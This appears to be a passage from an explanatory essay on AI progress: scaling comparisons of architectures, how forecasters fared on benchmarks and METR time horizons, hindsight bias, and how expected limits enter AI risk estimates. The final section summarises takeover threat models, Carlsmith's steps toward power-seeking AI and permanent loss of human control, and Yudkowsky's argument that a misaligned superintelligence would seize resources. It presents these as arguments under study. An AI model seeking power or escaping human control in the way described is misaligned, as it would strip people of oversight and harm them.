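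Some errors look like the ones Marcus described. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a well-known version of a riddle instead of the altered one, or accepted a false premise. Models from different companies also tended to fail on the same wording. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors. The models must share some weakness, but this pattern can't show whether it comes from their general design or their training data, since they have much of both in common.

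Visual perception does not look like a fixed limit. The strict score on images rose from 74% for GPT-6 Astra to 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 31% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to 62% for Fable 5.2. Those gains came within a few months, between successive versions of the same model.

### Comparing architectures as they grow

A finished model's test results reflect its training data and the company's other development choices as well as its architecture. Researchers can better isolate the effect of architecture by training different designs on the same text and comparing their loss curves.

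Early results suggested that design hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and about the same number of parameters. But in the worked example at the start, cutting the loss by 1% took about 1.7 times the compute, so closing a 3% gap would take roughly five times as much.

Kaplan and colleagues also compared transformers with LSTMs, recurrent networks that keep a running memory of the text. The LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as the transformers did, but they stopped improving after about 100 tokens of context, while the transformers continued to improve. In 2022, Yi Tay and colleagues at Google compared ten architectures and found that the best design at one size was not always the best at another.

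An earlier study estimated that better methods reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of that gain by removing improvements from a small transformer one at a time. Most improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements, including the switch from LSTMs, made training only 7.9 times as efficient.

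They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and measured how the loss above a floor of 1.9 shrank with compute. This excess loss was proportional to compute to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for transformers. The transformer's curve was steeper, so its advantage grew with scale. This conflicts with the finding of Hestness and colleagues that better architectures lower the curve without making it steeper. The comparison within the transformer family, however, was consistent with that finding, since a transformer without the refinements added since 2017 had almost the same exponent as a modern one.

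A small difference between exponents can have very large effects. Suppose two designs both reach a loss of 5.40 in a test with 10^15 operations, and their excess losses then shrink with the two exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

| Training compute | Loss of the older design | Loss of the newer design | Compute the older design needs to match the newer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 5.40 | 5.40 | The same |
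| 10^17 | 4.47 | 4.18 | 6 times as much |
| 10^19 | 3.79 | 3.39 | 36 times as much |
| 10^21 | 3.29 | 2.87 | 210 times as much |
| 10^23 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 1,300 times as much |

Someone who ran only the small test would conclude that the newer design was useless. Even a design that needed six times as much compute as its rival at 10^15 operations would match it at 10^17 and be about 200 times as efficient at 10^23, if it had the same steeper slope. A company that can't afford large experiments might never discover that such a design is better at scale.

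Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 2023 training budgets, around 10^22 operations. At that scale, they estimate that the switch from LSTMs to transformers was worth a factor of 352, and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the gains they could account for. Those gains total a factor of 3,360, still well short of 22,000.

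These figures are rough because they are extrapolated from tiny models over about five orders of magnitude. The total falls to 485 if the gap between the exponents is 25% smaller, and rises to almost 36,000 if it is 25% larger. Researchers have also put far more effort into learning how to scale transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech that also found a steeper curve for transformers.

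If this account is right, much of the apparently steady progress in methods comes from applying growing budgets to one or two old inventions. The measured rate of progress also depends on which older design is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers. Someone who forecasts research progress from the 63% figure could therefore expect rapid gains that don't occur.

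Newer designs are meant to run as efficiently as recurrent networks while keeping the transformer's strengths. Like recurrent networks, state-space models compress everything they have read into a fixed-size memory, but developers can train them in parallel. In 2024, Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia compared models with 8 billion parameters. Pure state-space models matched the transformer on many tests but were worse at copying from the input and learning from examples in it. A hybrid that kept a few of the transformer's attention layers, which let each position look up earlier ones, beat the transformer by almost three points on average over 12 standard tests. So far, the leading alternative to the transformer works best with some attention layers, and its main advantage is speed.

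### What a real limit would look like

An architectural limit could make a loss curve flatten before it reaches the irreducible error, the floor E in the Chinchilla equation. Nobody has measured that floor, so if a transformer's loss stopped falling at 1.9, the cause could be either the transformer or the unpredictability of language. To tell which, researchers would need another architecture whose loss on the same text fell below 1.9.

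Even then, small experiments could miss the limit. Suppose a third design also starts at a loss of 5.40 but levels off at 2.2, and its excess loss shrinks faster, with an exponent of −0.12. It would look slightly better than the newer design in the table at 10^17, 10^19 and 10^21 operations. It would fall behind only beyond about 3 × 10^22 operations, when a company might already have committed to it.

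In these studies, the LSTM flattened most clearly. It stopped benefiting from context after about 100 tokens, while the transformer continued to improve. Gundlach and colleagues would not have seen this because they trained on sequences of only 128 tokens. The floors they fitted for LSTMs and transformers were both close to 1.9. Nobody has shown a comparable plateau for transformers, but most comparisons between architectures are small, so this is weaker evidence against a limit than the unbroken loss curves of the largest models.

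The other sign would be a task on which scores stay at chance however much developers increase the model's size, data, post-training and reasoning. Near-zero scores from current models are not enough, because scores can rise quickly. In early 2026 the best models of two leading companies scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and within months one model had an almost perfect score. A convincing test would also need a measure that can detect partial progress, and its problems would all need to have solutions, which some of the problems in Apple's test did not.

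The claimed limit on multiplying long numbers in a single pass has come closest to holding. Adding parameters alone does not seem to let a standard transformer multiply longer numbers than it was trained on. But this is a limit on one way of training and using transformers, because different training can help, and a model that writes out its working or uses a calculator does not need this ability.

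None of these tests settles the objection that Sutton and others consider most important, which is that a released model does not keep learning. Multiplication problems, puzzles and short games are too brief to show the effect of months of practice. To test the objection, researchers would have to give a model and a person the same unfamiliar job and compare how much each improved over six months.

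## What forecasters expected, and which surprises could have been foreseen

Forecasters predict how well models will do and by when, so they run a greater risk of being wrong than critics who name tasks that models will keep failing. Many of those dates have passed. Most forecasts since 2021 underestimated progress, though a few well-known ones overestimated it.

### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

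In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, ran a contest to predict the best AI scores on two tests in June 2022. The contestants were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. One test was MMLU, the multiple-choice examination. The other was MATH, a set of problems from competitions for the best high-school students. The blog Planned Obsolescence gives the results:

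| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |

The superforecasters thought a score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. Steinhardt expected slower progress than they did, and believed most of his colleagues expected even slower progress than he did.

Extending the scaling trend would not have improved the forecast for MATH. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms. The forecasters missed a change of method. The 50% score came from Minerva, a Google model that was trained further on mathematical text, wrote out its reasoning, and chose the most common of many answers. In mid-2022 Steinhardt made new forecasts for July 2023 and did much better. The result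 on MATH fell at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a lower score a 41% chance, and the result on MMLU fell at his 66th.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of late 2022, superforecasters and subject experts debated their forecasts. Both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about 100 to 180 million dollars. According to the tournament's report, the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after the discussion. A few months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 had cost more than 100 million. Someone who expected budgets as small as the tournament's forecasts would have underestimated future models even with a perfect formula for predicting ability from compute.

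Surveys of AI researchers show a similar pattern. Researchers surveyed in 2016 overestimated progress in games and robotics and underestimated progress in language. Those surveyed in mid-2022 thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay, but months later ChatGPT and GPT-4 could write one.

### Test scores in 2025 and 2026

Forecasts for 2025 were better. Around the start of that year, 421 people made predictions in an AI Digest survey, and Epoch AI later compared the median answers with the actual results. The starting scores in this table include those of OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024.

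| Measure | Start of 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

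The median forecast missed the four percentage scores by 10 points on average, and half of that error came from Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Some forecasters had assumed the test was too hard for quick gains and had not extended its trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would suggest their models could carry out cyberattacks.

The forecasters did worse on questions that weren't about benchmark scores. Revenue was almost double their forecast. OpenAI raised its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which they had given only a 30% chance. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem. The group was unusual in that half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. But those who expected this sooner predicted benchmark scores about as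 well as those who expected it later.

A more representative panel's forecasts were further off. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, starting in June 2025. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%.

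Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined that panel, forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, for the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025. The results for the other three of his five formal forecasts were within his stated ranges. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

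Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also treated a gain from 2% to 4% as tiny. On an S-shaped curve, equal steps of progress multiply the odds of success by the same factor, and going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles them. Five doublings take a score from 2% to 40%, and five more take it to 95%. A forecaster who thinks in percentage points will therefore underestimate future gains while scores are low.

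### How the time horizon works

Tests like FrontierMath soon stop being useful to forecasters because scores can't exceed 100%. Many recent forecasts depend on METR's time horizon because it has no such ceiling. METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured by how long people take, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish much faster than people.

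For each model, METR fits a curve to the chance p of completing a task that takes a person t minutes:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The constant α reflects how strong the model is, and β shows how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.57. Doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of success by a factor that is also about 0.57. On this curve, GPT-5 has a 64% chance of completing a task of 1 hour 8 minutes and a 36% chance of completing one of 4 hours 34 minutes.

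These are averages over very uneven results. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently, the doubling time has been closer to four months. If the doubling time d stays constant, the horizon after a time T is today's horizon multiplied by 2^(T/d). The next table starts from 12 hours, roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and shows how long the horizon would take to reach a working month of 167 hours.

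| Doubling time | Growth per year | Time from 12 hours to a working month |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 27 months |
| 170 days | 4.4 times | 21 months |
| 4 months | 8 times | 15 months |

### Forecasts that used the horizon

METR's own long-run trend, a doubling of the time horizon every seven months, was too slow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes in February 2025. At that rate, the best model would have reached 2.7 hours a year later, less than a quarter of the estimate for Opus 4.6.

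Ajeya Cotra made the same mistake with a shorter forecast. On January 14, 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, she predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had a wide confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that were longer than eight hours at least once each. Cotra raised her guess to over 100 hours. That number is hard to check because METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had that spring.

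Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, erred in both directions. At the start of 2025 he saw good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached just over two hours. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and forecast a doubling time of about 170 days. Extrapolating from GPT-5 at that rate gives 4.8 hours for early February 2026, but progress sped up soon after his forecast, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 was more than twice that.

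The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. From the beginning, AI capabilities advanced more slowly than it predicted. In *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, tdo (2025) noted that the scenario had SWE-Bench Verified at 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best score was 75%. Another commenter read its curve for the 80% horizon as four hours at the end of 2025. By Todd's account, models passed three hours in April 2026. But the scenario underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Todd cites the AI 2027 team's estimate that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of the period.

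Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the story, did not consistently expect its pace themselves. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, their median dates for a superhuman programmer moved later during 2025, Kokotajlo's to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032. In April 2026, after the horizon's doubling time had shortened and they had seen Opus 4.6 at work, both moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. FutureSearch, which had been the most cautious group, moved its date only from 2032 to 2031. So a few months of data can shift an expert's date by more than a year in either direction.

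Politics was harder to forecast than technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the technical claims of *AI 2027* roughly on track, but points out that its prediction that China would merge its AI companies' efforts by mid-2026 has not come true. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* similarly anticipated chatbots, AI assistants and the size of the largest training run of 2024, but also predicted that the internet would split into ideological camps, which did not happen.

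AI company leaders have tended to predict faster progress than actually occurred. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Todd thinks people would have done well to assume that what the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

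### Objections to the horizon

An exponential trend can't continue forever, and critics argue that the data don't show how long this one will last. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models. The S-curve fit the data better than METR's exponential and put the turning point, where growth begins to slow, at June 6, 2025.

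An S-curve of this kind is halfway to its ceiling at the turning point. o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and GPT-5, from August, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Doubling those figures would put the ceiling at roughly 3 to 4.5 hours. Ge and colleagues dated their paper February 9, 2026. Later that month METR added an estimate for Opus 4.6, and even the low end of the estimate's confidence interval was above that range. METR had warned that small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings, because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential.

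Ge and colleagues did not offer the curve as a firm forecast, and its failure does not refute their broader argument. They also describe ability as the product of several technologies, each with its own S-curve. The product keeps growing almost exponentially as long as a new technology takes over when one levels off. On this account, the trend in the horizon will continue only if there are further breakthroughs. Their fit had non-reasoning ability slowing from November 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* supports the general point by fitting four reasonable curves that are similar for past dates but give very different forecasts.

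Other critics doubt the measurements because people were timed on only some of the tasks. Of the 31 longest tasks in METR's January 2026 set, only five had measured times, and experts estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for failed human attempts and uncertain times. A systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. In March 2026, METR also found a mistake of its own that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%.

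An error in the horizon shifts a forecast date less than an error in the doubling time does. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizon equals 1.2 doublings, so at four months per doubling it shifts the date by about five months. Changing the doubling time from four months to seven delays the forecast date for a horizon of one working month by nearly a year.

Successive doublings of the time horizon may not be equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from how 26 models did on them, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much easier step for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of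 the early growth in the horizon took less improvement than it seemed to. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon itself has grown exponentially. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no existing measure has units of equal size, so nobody can say whether AI ability as a whole is growing exponentially.

The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are neater than real work. When METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real problems from software projects, 38% of its solutions passed the automatic tests. METR reviewed a sample by hand and found none that the projects could have accepted without changes.

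In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR's 80% horizon with figures from inside companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how agents perform on its researchers' own work, and Google has published similar data. One estimate of METR's horizon for the best model on September 1, 2026, is 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend.

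The size of the gap is doubtful. The 26.7-hour figure was converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured. In October, Todd thought the 80% horizon was on track to reach six hours by the end of the year, and six hours is only 30 times OpenAI's figure. When Naam compares the same models in both settings, his ratios fall to 33 and 41.

An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as requests that turn out to be impossible. If 15% of tasks were like that, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to succeed 80% of the time overall. On GPT-5's curve, this would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to under 5, but the 50% horizon only from 137 minutes to 88. OpenAI's data fit this pattern. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four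 hours. OpenAI's internal 50% horizon must then be around two hours, about ten times its 80% horizon, compared with a ratio of between five and six for GPT-5 on METR's tasks.

Naam is still right that METR's figure isn't the length of job people can delegate to AI without supervision. If the time horizon on real work were always 133 times shorter, a forecast with a four-month doubling time would be about 28 months early. If the gap keeps growing, as he believes, the trend is of little use for predicting when AI will do that work. METR has begun to test less tidy tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially in November, but that when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff considered none of them useful.

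### A test for "predictable in retrospect"

After each of these surprises, someone has said that it was obvious from the trends. Such claims need care because knowing an outcome makes it seem to have been more likely. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how probable each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result put the probability of a British victory at about 34%, while people who were told that the British had won put it at about 57% after reading the same account. Other groups were told that one of the other outcomes had occurred, and each group also rated the outcome it was given as more probable. The effect remained even when people were asked to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

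Hindsight can also distort people's memory of their own forecasts. In a related study, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union to estimate the chances of various events. When people later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher numbers than they had for events they believed had happened.

Philosophers make a related distinction between predicting a fact and accommodating it. Dmitri Mendeleev accommodated the known elements when he arranged them in his periodic table, and he predicted gallium when he left a gap for it. William Whewell and John Stuart Mill disagreed in the 19th century about whether a successful prediction is better evidence for a theory than a fact known beforehand. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argued in 2004 that it often is, because someone who already has the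 data can keep adjusting a theory until it fits even the chance features of the data, and such a theory will do badly on new cases.

FrontierMath shows how hindsight lets us pick the forecast that fits the result. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025 expected the odds of solving a problem to keep multiplying at that year's pace. If she measured that pace from 2%, the record just before o3, she would have predicted about 90% for September 2026. If she measured it from o3's 24%, she would have predicted 55%. Both starting scores date from December 2024 and both are defensible, so the only reason to prefer the first is knowing that the actual score was 94%.

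A fair test of whether a surprise could have been foreseen needs a method that could have been fixed beforehand, using data available then. The method must predict a specific ability by a specific date, with a margin of error, and its failures must count as well as its successes. For example, some people in the AI Digest survey reasoned that scores rise quickly on the steep part of an S-curve. That reasoning would have worked for FrontierMath in 2026, but they applied it to SWE-Bench Verified in 2025 and their forecasts were too high.

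### Reasoning models in 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. It announced o3 that December. On the AIME mathematics competition, GPT-4o solved about 12% of problems and o1 about 74%. o3 raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that o3's results went well beyond what people had expected.

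Some of OpenAI's staff had expected this kind of progress since mid-2023. When Noam Brown, who had built game-playing systems, joined the company that July, he wrote publicly that he would look for a general version of the search that made programs strong at Go and poker. He thought it might one day make language models a thousand times better, and suggested people would pay for a slow, expensive computation if it produced a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

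In 2021 Andy Jones found a scaling law for programs he trained to play the board game Hex, in which about 15 times more compute during play could replace ten times more compute in training. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay also described models that write notes to themselves. A reader of both could reasonably have expected language models to gain from longer thinking.

Brown predicted a direction but gave no date, and he made his claim conditional on success. Jones's ratio held for a game in which a program can search through legal moves, and nobody knew how to make a language model search as productively. No published method would have predicted 74% on AIME in 2024, or anything close to it with a stated error.

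The misses are harder to count, because a large company pursues many ideas at once and outsiders hear mostly about those that worked. To judge whether OpenAI's staff could foresee reasoning models, we would need a list of everything they were equally hopeful about in 2023. The people who saw the first experiments also had evidence that others lacked, so reasoning models could have been fairly predictable inside OpenAI and a surprise to everyone else.

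### Olympiad gold in 2025

In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored at the gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of the six problems. This result is unusually easy to compare with earlier forecasts because two people with opposing views had recorded their odds. In late 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected progress to follow fairly smooth trends, gave AI about an 8% chance of gold by 2025. Yudkowsky, who expected more sudden jumps, gave it at least 16%.

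Both men gave probabilities for a specific ability by a specific date, and both thought success unlikely, so neither really predicted it. Yudkowsky's probability was 16%, twice Christiano's, so the result favours him by a factor of two. Someone who had considered their views equally credible should move to odds of two to one in Yudkowsky's favour, a modest change. The result is also some evidence against confidence in smooth trends, since Christiano relied on them more and gave the lower probability.

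A year later, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included a question about the same achievement. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. Both groups made these forecasts after Minerva had scored 50% on MATH, which was itself a large surprise.

Olympiad gold would have been much easier to forecast in 2024. That July, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points on the year's Olympiad problems, one point short of gold. People had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. Still, a forecaster could have predicted gold about a year ahead by extending that score by one point, though no method on record made it likely four years ahead.

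### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing problem of the rank of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer, according to Todd, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, and in November the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI.

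The experts on Murphy and colleagues' panel were less far off. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. If the chance is the same every year, 60% by 2040 implies roughly 7% by September 2026, which is the number Todd gave for the end of 2027 and now calls woefully off.

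Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did better. In July 2025 he predicted this kind of progress in mathematics, a forecast Marcus called "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit for making it when few others would. But one success doesn't show that he has a reliable way to predict AI progress, and nobody has counted how many of his other AI predictions were wrong.

Even FrontierMath, the obvious benchmark to use, could not have shown when AI would produce something like the Navier–Stokes solution, because its problems have known answers. The AI Digest forecasters predicted its 2025 score almost exactly, and one of the two extrapolations made at the end of that year was close for September 2026. But Todd had expected a larger gap between solving such problems and having new ideas, and no data could have shown how large it was. The 94% score also came in the same month as the Navier–Stokes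 solution, so anyone waiting for the test to be nearly solved would have had no warning.

A careful forecaster could have predicted by early 2025 that mathematics would be among the first fields where AI advanced. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result, and a formal proof is as checkable as any intellectual work. This reasoning gives a rough order, with mathematics ahead of subjects where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right. It would not have given a year or singled out the Riemann hypothesis from other famous problems whose proofs a computer could check just as well.

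## How expected limits enter forecasts of AI risk

Someone who expects language models to stop improving soon has an obvious reason to worry less about them. How much less depends on the person's other beliefs, which a simple formula separates:

risk = (1 − L) × A × C

L is the chance that some limit will prevent present methods from producing a dangerous ability, such as doing AI research without people or designing a biological weapon. A is the chance that, if there is no such limit, a system will have the ability by a given date. C is the chance that the ability then leads to a catastrophe.

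Suppose A is 0.7 and C is 0.1. A person who thinks a limit is likely, with L at 0.8, gets a risk of (1 − 0.8) × 0.7 × 0.1, or 1.4%. A person who puts L at 0.2 gets 5.6%. The table adds other values of C. None of these numbers is an estimate of the real risk.

| Chance of a limit, L | Risk if C is 0.01 | Risk if C is 0.1 | Risk if C is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.14% | 1.4% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.35% | 3.5% | 17.5% |
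| 0.2 | 0.56% | 5.6% | 28% |

Lowering L from 0.8 to 0.2 multiplies the estimated risk by four, whatever the value of C. But two people who agree on L can reach risk estimates that differ by a factor of 50 because they disagree about C.

Few people have published a number for L. The closest figure comes from the expert panel of Murphy and colleagues. In 2025, its members gave, on average, a 28% chance that AI in 2030 would be little better than in 2025, and a 23% chance of rapid progress. New laws or a lack of money could also cause such a plateau, so 28% is not an estimate of L. The panel's forecasts also became outdated quickly. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to score 90% or more on FrontierMath by 2030, but it passed that level in September 2026.

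The formula leaves out the chance that a limit stops present methods and researchers then find another method. Suppose they have a 20% chance of finding one by the same date, and C is 0.2 for the unfamiliar new systems. This adds L × 0.2 × 0.2 to the risk. The estimate rises to 4.6% for the person who thinks a limit is likely and 6.4% for the person who doubts it, so the two now differ by a factor of 1.4 instead of four.

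### Carlsmith's steps and Cotra's anchors

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied a longer series of probabilities in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considered systems that outperform the best people at important tasks such as research and persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He estimated the chance that each of six steps would happen by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had.

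| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways nobody intended, and do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until people have permanently lost control | 40% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

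Multiplying the probabilities gives about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. A limit on AI would affect only the first probability, that such systems would be feasible by 2070. If he had been certain of feasibility, the total would have risen from 5.1% to 7.9%, and if he had given it a 20% chance, the total would have fallen to 1.6%. Good evidence for a limit would therefore have changed his estimate more than good evidence against one, because he already thought feasibility more likely than not.

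Yudkowsky objects in general to estimates that multiply many probabilities like this, and calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to put any step close to 100%, so an argument with more steps gets a lower overall probability. Six steps at 90% each come to 53%, even if the person finds every step convincing.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, examines something close to Carlsmith's first step by estimating how much compute it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a model that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her estimates, based on comparisons with biology, ranged from about 10^24 operations, the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, to about 10^41, the computation all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. The estimates in between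 were for networks of roughly the brain's size and depended on how long the network would have to act before it received feedback on whether it had succeeded.

Cotra weighted each comparison and kept some probability for the possibility that all of them were too low. She then projected when a developer could afford the compute, given falling chip prices, better methods and rising budgets. Her median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

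This approach treats architecture as a factor in how much compute an ability requires. A poor design can still produce the ability, but it needs more compute, so the ability arrives later. If the compute developers can afford, adjusted for better methods, grows tenfold a year, a design that is a thousand times less efficient delays the ability by three years. Once budgets stop growing, the rate might fall to 2.5 times a year, and the same inefficiency would cause a delay of seven and a half years. If an architecture could never produce the ability, the compute requirement would be infinite. Cotra's calculation can account for that possibility only within the probability she reserved for requirements above all her estimates.

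In a 2021 reply, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, Yudkowsky objected that developers would probably reach general intelligence with a method that uses compute quite differently from either brains or the neural networks of 2020. Knowing how much compute the older methods need would then be little help in predicting the date. His objection weakens the forecast but doesn't support a later one, because an unknown method could arrive at any time.

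### What different people conclude from a limit

LeCun argues that the risk is low partly because present designs are weak. In May 2024 he wrote on X that before anyone urgently worked out how to control AI much smarter than people, researchers would need at least "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". This is an argument for a high L, but it can't be his whole case, because his own company is trying to build systems without the limits he describes. For those systems he relies on a low C, arguing that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate and that developers can build in objectives and guardrails that the system has to satisfy.

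Marcus also expects limits, but he doesn't conclude that AI is safe. In his 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he wrote that his immediate worry was "Mediocre AI that is unreliable" but widely used, with access to the outside world. Limits could make this kind of harm worse, because a model good enough for a bank or a hospital to adopt might stop improving before it becomes reliable.

Yudkowsky's case does not depend on language models, and he was making it well before the transformer existed. He argues that training selects systems for their behavior and does not let developers choose their goals. A system much more capable than people, with goals slightly different from theirs, would have reason to take the resources people need. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares apply this argument to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques".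 If language models hit a limit, he would expect the danger to come later from something else. His C is close to 1, so his estimate of the risk stays large even if L is high.

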